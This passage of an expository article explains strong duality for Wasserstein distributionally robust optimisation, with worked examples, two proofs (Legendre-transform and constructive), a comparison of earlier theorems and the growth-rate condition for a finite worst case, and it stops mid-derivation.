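# Strong duality for Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation: the growth-rate condition and when the dual holds

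## What is the worst-case problem, and what does its dual say?

Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation is a method for training models and making decisions when the probability distribution behind the data is uncertain. It minimises the average loss under the worst distribution within a given distance of the data, rather than the average loss on the data itself. The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability mass has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Infinitely many distributions typically lie within any positive distance of the data, so it is impossible to find the worst one by checking each in turn. The central theorem of the field replaces that search with a minimisation over a single non-negative number. This minimisation is called the dual problem, and strong duality means that the two problems have the same value.

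### From average loss to worst-case loss

Ordinary training starts with N examples, ẑ_1 to ẑ_N, and a loss f that depends on an example z and the model's parameters w. It picks the w with the smallest average loss over the examples. That average is the expected loss under the empirical distribution, which puts probability 1/N on each example. Ideally, training would minimise the expected loss under the distribution that produced the examples, which the empirical distribution only approximates. The chosen w partly fits accidents of the sample, so its loss tends to be higher on new data. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, list different communities' names for this effect, including overfitting, optimisation bias and the optimizer's curse.

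Robust optimisation, which Soyster proposed in 1973, drops the probabilities altogether. One fixes a set of possible data points and chooses w for the worst point in the set. Every point counts equally there, however unlikely it is, and Kuhn and colleagues point out that the resulting decisions can be too conservative for practical use. Distributionally robust optimisation lies between the two approaches. It keeps an average, but takes that average under the worst distribution from a set of candidates: one minimises, over w, the supremum of E_P[f(Z)] over all distributions P in the set. (A supremum is a least upper bound. It is a maximum whenever some candidate reaches it.)

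The worst case depends on the choice of set. In 1958 Herbert Scarf studied a newsvendor who must order stock before knowing the demand, and he allowed every demand distribution with a given mean and variance. Distributions with the same mean and variance can look very different, so such a set always includes implausible ones, however much data one has. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, cite earlier work showing that the worst-case distribution in Scarf's problem has just two demand levels, and that the order quantity that guards against it does badly under more likely distributions.

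The alternative is a ball containing all distributions within a chosen distance of a nominal distribution P̂. P̂ is usually the empirical distribution, but it can also be a fitted Gaussian. One can shrink the radius as data accumulate. At radius zero the ball contains only P̂, and the problem is ordinary training again. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) describes the opposite extreme. Once the radius of a Wasserstein ball is at least the largest distance between two possible data points, the ball contains every distribution that puts all its mass on a single point, and the problem becomes classical robust optimisation.

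### Moving mass

Kuhn and colleagues picture two distributions as two piles of sand. A coupling is a plan for reshaping the pile P̂ into the pile P: it fixes, for each starting point ẑ and each destination z, how much sand goes from one to the other. Formally, a coupling is a joint distribution of two points, Ẑ and Z, whose marginals (the distributions of each point taken alone) are P̂ and P. Moving a unit of mass from ẑ to z has a transport cost c(ẑ, z), and in the Wasserstein case this cost is d(ẑ, z)^p, where d is a metric on the data space and p is at least 1. Many couplings lead from one pile to the other. The Wasserstein distance of order p uses the cheapest:

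W_p(P̂, P) = ( minimum over couplings of E[ d(Ẑ, Z)^p ] )^(1/p)

The p-th root gives the result the same units as d. When both distributions are supported on finitely many points, finding the optimal coupling is the transportation problem of linear programming.

The order p determines how heavily the Wasserstein distance weights long moves relative to short ones. Suppose all the mass sits at one point. Shifting all of it by a distance of 1 gives a Wasserstein distance of 1 for every p. Moving one per cent of it by a distance of 100 gives 0.01 × 100 = 1 for p = 1, but √(0.01 × 10,000) = 10 for p = 2. A rare, extreme outlier therefore contributes no more to the distance than a slight shift of all the mass when p = 1, but far more when p = 2.

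The Wasserstein ball of radius ρ is the set of all distributions P with W_p(P̂, P) ≤ ρ. Its members need not be supported on the training examples. The ball includes the distribution obtained by shifting every example by a distance ρ, and also a continuous distribution that spreads each example's probability mass over the points within ρ of it.

A ball in Kullback-Leibler divergence, another common choice, has no such members when its centre is an empirical distribution. The divergence of P from P̂ is the average, under P, of the logarithm of the ratio of P's probability to P̂'s. It is infinite whenever P gives positive probability to an outcome with probability zero under P̂. The ball around an empirical distribution therefore contains only reweightings of the training examples, which can make hard examples more frequent but cannot change the examples themselves.

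The divergence also does not account for how far apart two points lie, because it compares probabilities only at the same point. Gao and Kleywegt show the consequence with histograms of grey values from 0 to 255 for three images: one recorded by a camera with poor contrast, the true scene, and a pathological picture too dark to show much detail. Measured from the recorded histogram, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 5.05 for the true image and only 2.33 for the dark one. Any Kullback-Leibler ball around the recorded histogram that contains the true image therefore also contains the dark one, and a ball with a radius between the two values contains the dark image but not the true one. The Wasserstein distance of order 1 reverses the ranking, with 30.7 for the true image and 84.0 for the dark one, because restoring the contrast takes fairly short moves outward along the grey scale, whereas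 darkening the picture takes long moves from the bright end to the dark end.

The example suits the Wasserstein distance because the error shifts grey values, and a transport cost measures such shifts. If the concern is that a sample contains the right cases in the wrong proportions, a ball of reweightings may well be the better model. Some divergences also allow mass to move outside the data. Gao and Kleywegt mention Burg entropy, which has the opposite fault. It lets some mass move to any other grey value, and the amount depends only on the radius, not on how extreme that value is.

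### A budget and a price

Now fix the parameters w and write the loss simply as f(z). The primal problem asks for the worst-case expected loss over the Wasserstein ball:

sup { E_P[f(Z)] : W_p(P̂, P) ≤ ρ }

Its unknown is a distribution. The dual problem has one number as its unknown, the multiplier λ:

min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ^p + E_P̂[φ_λ(Ẑ)] }, where φ_λ(ẑ) = sup over z of { f(z) − λ d(ẑ, z)^p }

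When P̂ is the empirical distribution, the expectation in the dual is the plain average of φ_λ(ẑ_1), …, φ_λ(ẑ_N).

The primal problem can be pictured as an adversary moving the data to make the loss as large as possible within a budget. The condition W_p ≤ ρ means that the average transport cost may not exceed ρ^p, which is why the dual contains ρ^p and not ρ. (*A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, by Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), writes ρ for the budget itself, so its general formula has λρ in the same place.) Because the budget applies to the average over all N examples, one example may move far if the others move little, so the adversary has to weigh all the examples against one another.

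The dual replaces the limit with a penalty of λ for each unit of transport cost. The adversary can now move mass any distance, subject to this penalty. The examples are no longer linked, so the best move for each is a separate problem: starting from ẑ, find the z with the largest loss after subtracting the penalty. The value of that problem is the penalised loss φ_λ(ẑ). It is never smaller than f(ẑ), because staying at ẑ incurs no penalty. *Distributionally Robust Risk Evaluation with Low-Rank Perturbations* (2026) uses the name "priced losses" for the analogous quantity in a related problem. In convex analysis, −φ_λ is known as the Moreau-Yosida regularisation of −f.

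The remaining term, λρ^p, is λ times the transport budget ρ^p. A small λ lets the adversary move the data far, which makes the penalised losses large, while a large λ keeps the data near their starting points but makes λρ^p large. Minimising over λ balances these effects, and the search is easy because the objective is a convex function of one variable. Where the worst-case loss varies smoothly with the budget, its slope is the best λ, so a small increase in the budget raises the worst-case loss by about λ per unit.

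For any λ, the dual objective is an upper bound on the worst-case expected loss. This is weak duality, and it is easy to prove. Strong duality, the claim that the best of these bounds is exact, is harder to prove.

### One data point and a linear loss

One example uses the real line with the usual distance, a single data point at 0, the loss f(z) = z and the order p = 1. P̂ has all its mass at 0, so it has only one coupling with any given P, and W_1(P̂, P) is the mean of |Z| under P. The ball consists of the distributions for which this mean is at most ρ. Since the mean of Z cannot exceed the mean of |Z|, no distribution in the ball has an expected loss above ρ. Moving all the mass to the point ρ gives an expected loss of ρ, so the value of the primal problem is ρ.

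The dual requires φ_λ(0), the supremum of z − λ|z| over z. If λ < 1, this expression grows without bound as z increases, so the supremum is infinite. If λ ≥ 1, the expression is never positive and equals 0 at z = 0, so the supremum is 0. The dual objective is therefore infinite for λ < 1 and equal to λρ for λ ≥ 1. Its minimum is ρ, attained at λ = 1, the same value as before. This agrees with a general bound that Gao and Kleywegt note. If f changes by at most L per unit of distance, no distribution in a W_1 ball of radius ρ can shift the expected loss by more than Lρ, and here L = 1.

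In this example, the threshold λ = 1 is the growth rate of the loss, which determines whether the worst-case value is finite. At λ = 1, every z ≥ 0 maximises z − |z|, because the expression is zero there and negative for z < 0. The primal problem also has more than one solution, since placing half the mass at 2ρ, or one per cent of it at 100ρ, also uses up the budget and gives a mean of ρ. The optimal λ therefore gives the worst-case value but does not identify a unique worst-case distribution.

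When p = 2, the ball consists of the distributions for which the mean of Z² is at most ρ². The penalised loss φ_λ(0) is the supremum of z − λz², which equals 1/(4λ) and is finite for every λ > 0. The dual objective λρ² + 1/(4λ) is smallest at λ = 1/(2ρ), where it equals ρ. The worst-case mean is again ρ, but only the distribution with all its mass at ρ attains it. Because the constraint is on squared distance, a small part of the mass cannot move far enough to raise the mean to ρ.

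### Three dualities

The word "duality" attaches to three different results in this literature.

- Kantorovich duality concerns the distance between two fixed distributions: the least cost of moving the sand equals the largest profit of a haulier who buys it at the origins and sells it at the destinations, at prices that never make the service dearer than moving the sand oneself.
- The duality of the worst-case expectation keeps w fixed, lets P range over the ball, and equates the largest expected loss with the minimum over λ.
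- Minimax duality concerns the order of play between the person who chooses w and the adversary who chooses P, and equates the minimum over w of the worst-case loss with the maximum over P of the best achievable loss.

The last two are easy to confuse because both involve a worst-case distribution and are called "strong duality". Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026), in *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets*, reserve the name "dual DRO problem" for the version in which the adversary moves first. Their proof that the order of play makes no difference assumes, among other things, that the loss is convex in the decision w and is the largest of finitely many concave functions of the data. Duality for the worst-case expectation doesn't require convexity in w, because w is fixed. If a model's loss is highly non-convex in its parameters, the minimax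 equality may well fail, but the formula with λ is still correct at each value of w.

### Equality, finiteness, attainment, computation

Strong duality means that the worst-case problem and its dual have the same value, but it does not guarantee three other properties one might hope for. The values agree at every positive radius under mild conditions. The main condition, which Zhang and colleagues call the interchangeability principle, is that maximising point by point and then averaging must give the same result as maximising the average over couplings.

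The common value of the two problems may be infinite. This happens when the data point is still at 0 and the order is still p = 1, but the loss is z². If the adversary moves a fraction 1/k of the mass to the point kρ, the transport cost is ρ for every k, while the expected loss is kρ², which grows without limit as k increases. The dual value is also infinite, because φ_λ(0) is infinite for every λ ≥ 0. The duality theorem therefore holds, but it gives no finite bound on the expected loss.

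The worst-case problem can have a finite value that no distribution in the ball attains. Suppose the loss is 0 for z ≤ 1 and z − 1 for z > 1. Moving a small fraction q of the mass from 0 to ρ/q gives a distribution at distance ρ from the nominal one, with expected loss ρ − q. As q shrinks, the expected loss approaches ρ, which is also the dual value. No distribution in the ball reaches ρ, because moving mass from 0 to 1 uses up distance without adding any loss.

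According to *A Primal Perspective on Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), reformulation through a dual is arguably the dominant way of solving distributionally robust problems, and strong duality makes the reformulation exact. The dual can still be hard to compute. Each evaluation of its objective takes N maximisations over z, one for each data point, and *Scenario-based Regularization* (2025) cautions that any of these may itself be a nontrivial optimisation problem. If the loss has many local maxima in z, as the loss of a neural network usually does, a numerical search may stop at one below the global maximum. The computed φ_λ is then too small, and the resulting "upper bound" can lie below the true worst case.

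## Why does the dual equal the worst case?

Weak duality takes only a few lines to prove. The reverse inequality, that the worst-case expected loss is at least the dual value, is harder, but two proofs of it use little more than the properties of convex functions of one variable. Zhang and colleagues prove it by studying how the worst-case loss changes with the transport budget, and Gao and Kleywegt by constructing distributions in the ball whose expected losses approach the dual value.

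The running example has a single data point at 0 on the real line and a loss of 1 if z > 1 and 0 otherwise. The expected loss is the probability that z, which could be the load on a beam, exceeds its limit of 1. To raise this probability, the adversary must move mass from 0 past 1. Since 1^p = 1, this uses slightly more than 1 unit of the budget per unit of mass for every order p. With a budget of ρ^p = 0.3, the adversary can move any fraction of the mass below 0.3, so the worst-case expected loss is the supremum, 0.3.

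### Every multiplier gives an upper bound

To prove weak duality, take any distribution P in the ball and any λ ≥ 0. Because W_p(P̂, P) ≤ ρ, some coupling of P̂ and P has an average transport cost of at most ρ^p. Under this coupling the destination Z has distribution P, so one can compute the expected loss by averaging f(Z) over the coupling. Subtracting and adding λ times the cost gives

E_P[f(Z)] = E[ f(Z) − λ d(Ẑ, Z)^p ] + λ E[ d(Ẑ, Z)^p ]

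The last term is at most λρ^p. In the other expectation, f(Z) − λ d(Ẑ, Z)^p never exceeds φ_λ(Ẑ), because φ_λ(ẑ) is the supremum of exactly this expression over all destinations. The penalised loss depends only on the starting point, which has distribution P̂. Therefore

E_P[f(Z)] ≤ λρ^p + E_P̂[φ_λ(Ẑ)]

The right-hand side does not involve P, so it bounds the supremum over the whole ball. This supremum does not depend on λ, so the bound still holds after minimising the right-hand side over λ. If the expectation of φ_λ is infinite, the inequality holds but gives no finite bound.

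Setting λ = 1 in the example gives φ_1(0) = 0, because the loss never exceeds |z|^p. The bound then becomes P(Z > 1) ≤ ρ^p, which is Markov's inequality applied to |Z|^p. Weak duality generalises this to other losses and starting distributions, and λ can be chosen to give the best bound.

The derivation uses two upper bounds. The first replaces the actual transport cost with ρ^p, and it is exact if the coupling's transport cost equals ρ^p or if λ = 0. The second replaces the penalised expression with φ_λ, and it is exact if the coupling sends mass to maximisers of that expression with probability one. If a distribution and a multiplier meet both conditions, the distribution is a worst case and the multiplier solves the dual. Strong duality requires only that distributions in the ball have objective values arbitrarily close to the dual value.

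The dual does not automatically equal the worst case. Suppose the adversary in the example may not split the data point's mass. With a budget of 0.3, this adversary cannot move the point past 1, so the largest achievable loss is 0. The penalised loss depends only on the best move of a single point, so it is unchanged and the dual value is still 0.3. The dual is therefore exact only for the adversary who may split mass, and both proofs of strong duality use that freedom.

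### The worst-case loss as a function of the budget

Let t = ρ^p be the transport budget and V(t) the worst-case expected loss with that budget. Zhang and colleagues assume only that the loss is measurable with nominal expectation above minus infinity, and that the transport cost is measurable, non-negative and zero from a point to itself. (Measurability means, roughly, that the relevant probabilities and averages make sense.) From these assumptions they derive the properties of V they need.

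V(t) is at least the nominal expected loss, because leaving all the mass in place uses none of the budget. V is nondecreasing, because a larger budget allows more distributions. It is also concave, though proving this takes a short argument.

Choose two budgets t_0 and t_1, a distribution P_0 that the adversary can reach with budget t_0, and a distribution P_1 that the adversary can reach with t_1. Each comes with a coupling that describes how to move the mass. Now pick a number s between 0 and 1. At every starting point, move a fraction 1 − s of the mass according to the plan for P_0 and the remaining fraction s according to the plan for P_1. The result is a coupling of P̂ with the mixture (1 − s)P_0 + sP_1. Its average cost is at most (1 − s)t_0 + s t_1, and its expected loss is the same weighted average of the two expected losses. Since P_0 and P_1 can be as close to optimal as one likes,

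V((1 − s)t_0 + s t_1) ≥ (1 − s)V(t_0) + sV(t_1)

which is the definition of concavity. For a general transport cost there may be no cheapest coupling, so Zhang and colleagues take couplings within a small ε of the least cost and let ε shrink to zero.

The argument places no condition on the shape of f. In the example, f is a step function, but V(t) = min(t, 1) is still concave. V is concave because the transport cost and the expected loss are both averages, so mixing two plans mixes both quantities in the same proportion. This is also why the argument uses t rather than ρ. If the data point is at 0, the loss is z² and p = 2, then V = ρ² = t, which is linear in t but convex in ρ.

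Concavity can fail when the budget limits something other than an average. With the Wasserstein distance of order infinity, the budget limits the longest move, so no mass may travel further than ρ. In the example, the worst-case loss is 0 for ρ ≤ 1 and jumps to 1 for any larger radius. For radii under 1, the method below would return ρ instead of 0. Zhang and colleagues derive a different formula for this distance, which finds the largest loss within distance ρ of each starting point and averages these losses over the starting points. It holds when the data space is complete and separable and the cost is continuous.

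### Transforming twice

The Legendre transform describes a concave function by the straight lines that lie above its graph. For each slope λ ≥ 0, define

V*(λ) = sup over t ≥ 0 of { V(t) − λt }

V*(λ) is the smallest number b for which the line b + λt stays on or above the graph of V. (Textbooks usually define the transform of a convex function h as the supremum of λt − h(t). Zhang and colleagues apply that definition to −V at the slope −λ, which gives the same number.) In the example, V*(λ) is 1 − λ for λ ≤ 1 and 0 for larger λ.

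The proof computes V* in terms of the loss and then recovers V from V*. V(t) is itself a supremum, taken over all distributions whose transport cost from P̂ is at most t. So V*(λ) is the supremum of E_P[f(Z)] − λt over all pairs of a budget t and a distribution P that fits within it. For a given P, the best choice of t is the smallest one allowed, which is the transport cost of P itself. Hence

V*(λ) = sup over P of { E_P[f(Z)] − λ W_p(P̂, P)^p }

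The limit on transport has turned into a penalty. The quantity W_p(P̂, P)^p is the least average cost over all couplings of P̂ and P, and subtracting λ times a minimum is the same as maximising over couplings after subtracting λ times the cost. This gives

V*(λ) = sup over couplings of E[ f(Z) − λ d(Ẑ, Z)^p ]

The couplings here are all joint distributions whose first marginal is P̂. The second marginal is free.

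The next step moves the supremum inside the expectation. If the adversary can choose a destination separately for each starting point, then the best total comes from making the best choice at every point and averaging:

V*(λ) = E_P̂[φ_λ(Ẑ)]

The interchangeability principle justifies this step, which is elementary when P̂ is the empirical distribution of N examples. For each ẑ_i, we choose a destination whose penalised value is within ε of φ_λ(ẑ_i), or above an arbitrarily large number M if φ_λ(ẑ_i) is infinite. Sending the mass of each example to its chosen destination defines a coupling, and the average penalised value under this coupling can be made as close as we like to the average of the φ_λ(ẑ_i). When P̂ is continuous, we must choose uncountably many destinations, and the principle ensures that the choices can be combined into a probability distribution. Zhang and colleagues show that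 the dual formula holds at every positive radius if and only if the principle holds for every λ > 0. Without the principle, the version with a supremum over couplings is still correct, but it can no longer be computed point by point.

It remains to recover V from V*. Suppose first that V is finite, and fix a budget t > 0. A concave function has a supporting line at every interior point of its domain, meaning a line that touches the graph there and lies on or above it everywhere else. Call its slope λ̂, so that V(s) ≤ V(t) + λ̂(s − t) for all s ≥ 0. The slope cannot be negative, because V never falls as the budget grows. Rearranging,

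V(s) − λ̂s ≤ V(t) − λ̂t for all s ≥ 0

The supremum that defines V*(λ̂) is therefore V(t) − λ̂t, which means that V(t) = λ̂t + V*(λ̂). For any other λ, the definition of V* gives V(t) ≤ λt + V*(λ). Together,

V(t) = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λt + V*(λ) } = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ^p + E_P̂[φ_λ(Ẑ)] }

and this is strong duality. The value λ = 0 needs a remark, since the interchangeability condition concerns positive multipliers only. As λ falls to 0, both V*(λ) and the expectation of φ_λ rise to their values at 0, so they agree there too.

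Zhang and colleagues replace the supporting line with the standard theorem of convex analysis that transforming a well-behaved convex function twice returns the original. The advantage of the supporting line is that it identifies the optimal multiplier as the slope of V at the chosen budget. It also shows why the theorem requires a positive radius, since at t = 0 the graph of V may jump or start out vertically, and then no line of finite slope touches it there.

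The proof treats an infinite worst case separately. Suppose V(t_1) is infinite for some t_1 > 0. Then V is infinite for every larger budget, because V never decreases. Any smaller positive budget is a weighted average of 0 and t_1, and V(0) is above minus infinity, so V is infinite there too by concavity. The worst-case loss is therefore infinite at every positive radius or at none. In the infinite case, V(t) − λt is still infinite for every t > 0, so V*(λ) and the expectation of φ_λ are infinite for every λ. The primal and dual values are then both plus infinity.

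If V is finite, by contrast, the supporting line shows that V*(λ̂) is finite, but V* can still be infinite at other multipliers. For example, the linear loss f(z) = z with the data point at 0 and p = 1 gives V(t) = t. No line with a slope below 1 stays above that graph, so V*(λ) is infinite for λ < 1.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that because V is finite and concave, it is continuous at every t > 0. The value is therefore the same whether or not the ball includes the distributions at distance exactly ρ > 0.

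### Building a distribution that nearly reaches the bound

The Legendre transform establishes that the two values agree without producing a single bad distribution. The proof by Gao and Kleywegt does produce one. It starts from the dual objective

h(λ) = λρ^p + E_P̂[φ_λ(Ẑ)]

and reads a near-optimal way of moving the mass off its slope. Assume that the growth rate κ is finite, so that h is finite for every λ > κ. (If κ is infinite, Gao and Kleywegt prove separately that both values are infinite.) The function h is convex and tends to infinity as λ grows, and it has a minimiser λ* ≥ κ.

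For a fixed start ẑ and destination z, f(z) − λ d(ẑ, z)^p is a line in λ with slope −d(ẑ, z)^p. The penalised loss is the upper envelope of these lines, so where a single destination is best, the envelope has the slope of that destination's line. After averaging over the data, the slope of h at λ is therefore ρ^p minus the average transport cost of the adversary's best moves at that λ. If h has slope zero at λ*, this average transport cost is exactly ρ^p. The best moves then meet both conditions for equality in weak duality, and the resulting distribution is a worst case.

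Often, however, h has a kink at its minimum. In the example with a budget of 0.3, h(λ) is 0.3λ plus the larger of 1 − λ and 0, so its slope changes from −0.7 to 0.3 at λ = 1. When λ is 0.9, the adversary does best by moving the data point just past 1, at a transport cost of slightly more than 1. When λ is 1.1, the adversary does best by leaving it at 0, which has no transport cost. The first choice exceeds the budget and the second uses none of it. The adversary can use exactly 0.3 by moving just under 30 per cent of the mass slightly beyond 1 and leaving the rest at 0, which brings the expected loss as close as one likes to 0.3.

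A higher price can never make the adversary's best moves more expensive in transport. Let z_1 be a best destination at price λ_1, with cost c_1, and z_2 a best destination at a higher price λ_2, with cost c_2. Since each is at least as good as the other at its own price,

f(z_1) − λ_1c_1 ≥ f(z_2) − λ_1c_2 and f(z_2) − λ_2c_2 ≥ f(z_1) − λ_2c_1

Adding the two inequalities cancels the losses and leaves (λ_2 − λ_1)(c_1 − c_2) ≥ 0, so c_1 ≥ c_2. At the minimiser λ* of h, the slope is at most zero just to the left and at least zero just to the right. The best moves therefore have an average transport cost of at least ρ^p when λ is just below λ*, and at most ρ^p when λ is just above it.

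The general construction follows the example. Suppose λ* > κ, and choose λ_1 slightly below λ* and λ_2 slightly above it. For each starting point ẑ, let T_1(ẑ) be nearly the furthest destination whose penalised value with multiplier λ_1 is within ε of the supremum. Let T_2(ẑ) be nearly the closest destination whose penalised value with multiplier λ_2 is within ε of the supremum. Then move a fraction q of the mass by T_1 and the rest by T_2, with q chosen to bring the average transport cost to ρ^p. Because the destinations are only nearly the furthest and nearly the closest, the average cost may exceed ρ^p by some small δ. Gao and Kleywegt correct this by leaving a fraction δ/(ρ^p + δ) of all the mass where it started.

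To estimate the expected loss, turn the definition of a near-maximiser around:

f(T_1(ẑ)) ≥ φ_λ₁(ẑ) + λ_1 d(ẑ, T_1(ẑ))^p − ε

The same holds for T_2 with the multiplier λ_2. In the weighted average over both maps, the penalised losses come to about E_P̂[φ_λ*(Ẑ)]. The weighted transport costs total roughly ρ^p and both multipliers are close to λ*, so adding the penalties back contributes about λ*ρ^p. As λ_1 and λ_2 approach λ* and ε and δ shrink, the expected loss approaches the dual value h(λ*). By weak duality, no distribution in the ball has an expected loss above h(λ*), so the supremum over the ball equals the dual value.

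This construction is unavailable when the only minimiser is λ* = κ, because h is infinite for every λ below κ. Gao and Kleywegt split this case in two. If κ = 0, near-maximisers at a tiny positive λ use less than the full budget, but the unused part is multiplied by λ, which is almost zero, so it does not matter. This happens in the example when the budget is 2. The adversary needs only about 1 to move all the mass past the limit and would gain nothing by using the rest.

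If κ > 0, the unused part of the budget matters. Near-maximisers at a multiplier slightly above κ leave some of the budget unused, and the adversary must use it at a gain of about κ per unit of transport cost. The expected penalised loss is infinite at any multiplier κ′ slightly below κ, and from this Gao and Kleywegt deduce that there are moves of arbitrarily large average cost that raise the loss by at least κ′ per unit of cost. Giving such moves a suitably small weight uses exactly the remaining budget. The loss that is 0 up to z = 1 and z − 1 beyond it is an example when p = 1. Its growth rate is 1, the dual minimum is at λ* = 1, and the adversary moves nothing at any higher multiplier. The adversary therefore uses the whole budget to move a small fraction of the mass very far.

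Because T_1 and T_2 only have to come close to the supremum, the proof works even where no best destination exists. In the beam example there is none at a price of 0.9, since the adversary wants to stop as soon as possible after 1 but not at 1 itself. The loss in that example is not upper semicontinuous, because it takes the lower value at its jump and an upper semicontinuous function would take the higher one. An early version of the paper by Gao and Kleywegt assumed upper semicontinuity, but the last version requires only that the loss be measurable and have a finite nominal expectation. They explain there that the stronger assumption helps to guarantee that a worst-case distribution exists, but is not needed for the two values to be equal.

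### What the successive proofs assumed

Earlier work treated the worst-case problem as a linear programme with infinitely many unknowns, because the expected loss and the transport cost are both linear in the coupling. If P̂ has N equally weighted points, the coupling has to satisfy N equations, which require mass 1/N to leave each point, and one inequality, which keeps the transport cost within the budget. Finding a measure with finitely many prescribed averages is called a problem of moments. A finite linear programme with a finite optimal value has the same value as its dual, but an infinite one may not, so a proof that takes this approach has to check extra conditions that rule out a gap between the two values.

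Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn took this route early on in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2018), as did Zhao and Guan in *Data-Driven Risk-Averse Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Metric* (2018). According to Gao and Kleywegt, both papers consider only the order p = 1 and rely on the Hahn-Banach theorem, a general result about separating convex sets in infinite-dimensional spaces. Zhen, Kuhn and Wiesemann used conic duality again in *A Unified Theory of Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023). They rule out a duality gap with a Slater condition, which requires a feasible point that satisfies the inequality constraints strictly.

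*Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2019) extended the result to nominal distributions that need not be empirical. According to Zhang and colleagues, the proof represents the data space as the limit of a growing sequence of compact subsets and applies infinite-dimensional convex duality. Gao and Kleywegt worked on the same problem independently and had learned of this result by the time they finished the first version of their paper.

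The table follows Zhang and colleagues' comparison, with details from Gao and Kleywegt. A Polish space is a complete metric space with a countable dense subset, such as Euclidean space. A "piecewise concave" function is the pointwise maximum of finitely many concave functions. "Borel" distributions include practically every distribution that arises on Polish spaces, including continuous ones.

| Result | Transport cost | Loss | Nominal distribution | Data space | Method |
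|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn | norm | piecewise concave | empirical | convex subset of Euclidean space | conic duality |
| Zhao and Guan | continuous | bounded | empirical | convex and compact | conic duality |
| Blanchet and Murthy | lower semicontinuous | upper semicontinuous | any Borel distribution | Polish | approximation by compact sets |
| Gao and Kleywegt | d^p with p ≥ 1 | measurable, with finite nominal expectation | any Borel distribution | Polish | explicit construction |
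| Zhen, Kuhn and Wiesemann | convex | piecewise concave | empirical | convex subset of Euclidean space | conic duality with a Slater condition |
| Zhang and colleagues | any measurable cost that is zero from a point to itself | measurable, with nominal expectation above minus infinity | any, given the interchangeability principle | any, given the interchangeability principle | Legendre transform |

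The rows are not quite a ranking. Gao and Kleywegt note that their proof also works for costs that are not powers of a metric, including some that are not even lower semicontinuous. The narrow assumptions in the conic duality rows are useful too. Gao and Kleywegt note that, under certain conditions, the two 2018 papers turn the worst-case problem into a finite-dimensional convex one, which a general duality theorem does not do by itself.

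For an ordinary training problem, with N examples in Euclidean space and a continuous loss, the more general theorems by Blanchet and Murthy, by Gao and Kleywegt, and by Zhang and colleagues all give the same equality. Their generality matters in less standard problems, such as the process control problem to which Gao and Kleywegt apply their theorem. Each data point in that problem is a finite set of event times in [0, 1]. The space of such data is infinite-dimensional and not convex, so theorems that assume a convex subset of Euclidean space do not cover it.

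Zhang and colleagues apply their result to Markov decision processes, in which a controller acts repeatedly and each action influences the next state. Distributionally robust planning works backwards from the last period, at each period taking the worst-case expectation of the value function computed for the following one. This value function plays the role of the loss, but it results from earlier minimisations and maximisations and may not be semicontinuous or even Borel measurable. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier work often avoided this difficulty by assuming finitely or countably many states. They show that the interchangeability principle still holds, so they can apply the dual at every period without that restriction.

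Of the two elementary proofs, the one using the Legendre transform is much shorter. It isolates the exact condition under which the formula holds and shows how the worst-case value varies with the radius. The construction by Gao and Kleywegt is longer and has to handle the boundary case λ* = κ separately, but it yields a distribution inside the ball whose expected loss is within any chosen tolerance of the dual value, together with the moves that produce it. Someone who wants to inspect the data on which a model would do badly needs such a distribution, because the dual value is only a number.

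## How fast may the loss grow before the worst case is infinite?

Both proofs allow the primal and dual values to be plus infinity together, but an infinite bound on the expected loss is useless. Whether the common value is finite usually depends on how the loss behaves far from the data. Moving a unit of mass over a distance d uses d^p of the adversary's transport budget. If the loss eventually outgrows every multiple of d^p, the adversary can raise the expected loss without limit by moving a tiny fraction of the mass very far. If the loss grows no faster than some multiple of d^p, the worst-case expected loss is finite at every radius, apart from exceptional cases described below. The growth rate κ makes this comparison exact.

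### The definition

Gao and Kleywegt define the growth rate through the expected penalised loss:

κ = inf { λ ≥ 0 : E_P̂[φ_λ(Ẑ)] < ∞ }

If the expectation is infinite for every λ, then κ = ∞. Since φ_λ(ẑ) never increases with λ, the expectation is finite for every λ above κ and infinite for every λ below it.

At λ = κ, φ_λ can be finite or infinite. With a single data point at 0 and p = 1, the linear loss f(z) = z has κ = 1 and φ_1(0) = 0. The loss that equals z + √z for z ≥ 0 and 0 for z < 0 also has κ = 1, because √z is negligible next to z when z is large, but φ_1(0) is now the supremum of √z, which is infinite.

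κ also has a meaning in terms of V(t), the worst-case expected loss with transport budget t = ρ^p. The expectation of φ_λ equals the supremum over t of V(t) − λt. Since V is concave, this supremum is finite if λ exceeds the slope of V at very large budgets, and infinite if λ is below that slope. So κ is the limit of V(t)/t as t grows, which is the adversary's gain per unit of budget when the budget is very large.

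The growth rate κ depends on the loss, the metric, the order and the nominal distribution, but not on the radius. Because the loss depends on the model's parameters, κ does too. In *A Robust Learning Algorithm for Regression Models Using Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Chen and Paschalidis (2017) use the absolute residual |y − β·x| as the loss for linear regression, where x holds the features, y is the response and β the coefficients. With p = 1 and a distance given by a norm, the growth rate of this loss is the dual norm of the vector (−β, 1). For Euclidean distance this is √(‖β‖² + 1), so the loss grows faster for models with larger coefficients.

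### A test on the loss alone

Applying the definition directly requires φ_λ, which may be hard to compute. Gao and Kleywegt prove an equivalent test that involves only the loss. Suppose that P̂ has a finite p-th moment, meaning that the nominal expectation of d(Ẑ, z_0)^p is finite for some point z_0. (The triangle inequality then makes it finite for every point.) Under this assumption κ is finite exactly when there are a point z_0 and constants L and M such that

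f(z) − f(z_0) ≤ L d(z, z_0)^p + M for all z

The constant L limits growth at large distances. M allows for anything the loss does nearby, including jumps.

To prove one direction, suppose κ is finite and choose any λ > κ. The expectation of φ_λ is then finite, so φ_λ(z_0) is finite for some point z_0. Since φ_λ(z_0) is the supremum of f(z) − λ d(z, z_0)^p over z, we have f(z) ≤ φ_λ(z_0) + λ d(z, z_0)^p for every z. This is the required inequality with L = λ and M = φ_λ(z_0) − f(z_0).

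For the converse, assume the inequality. The triangle inequality and the convexity of the p-th power give

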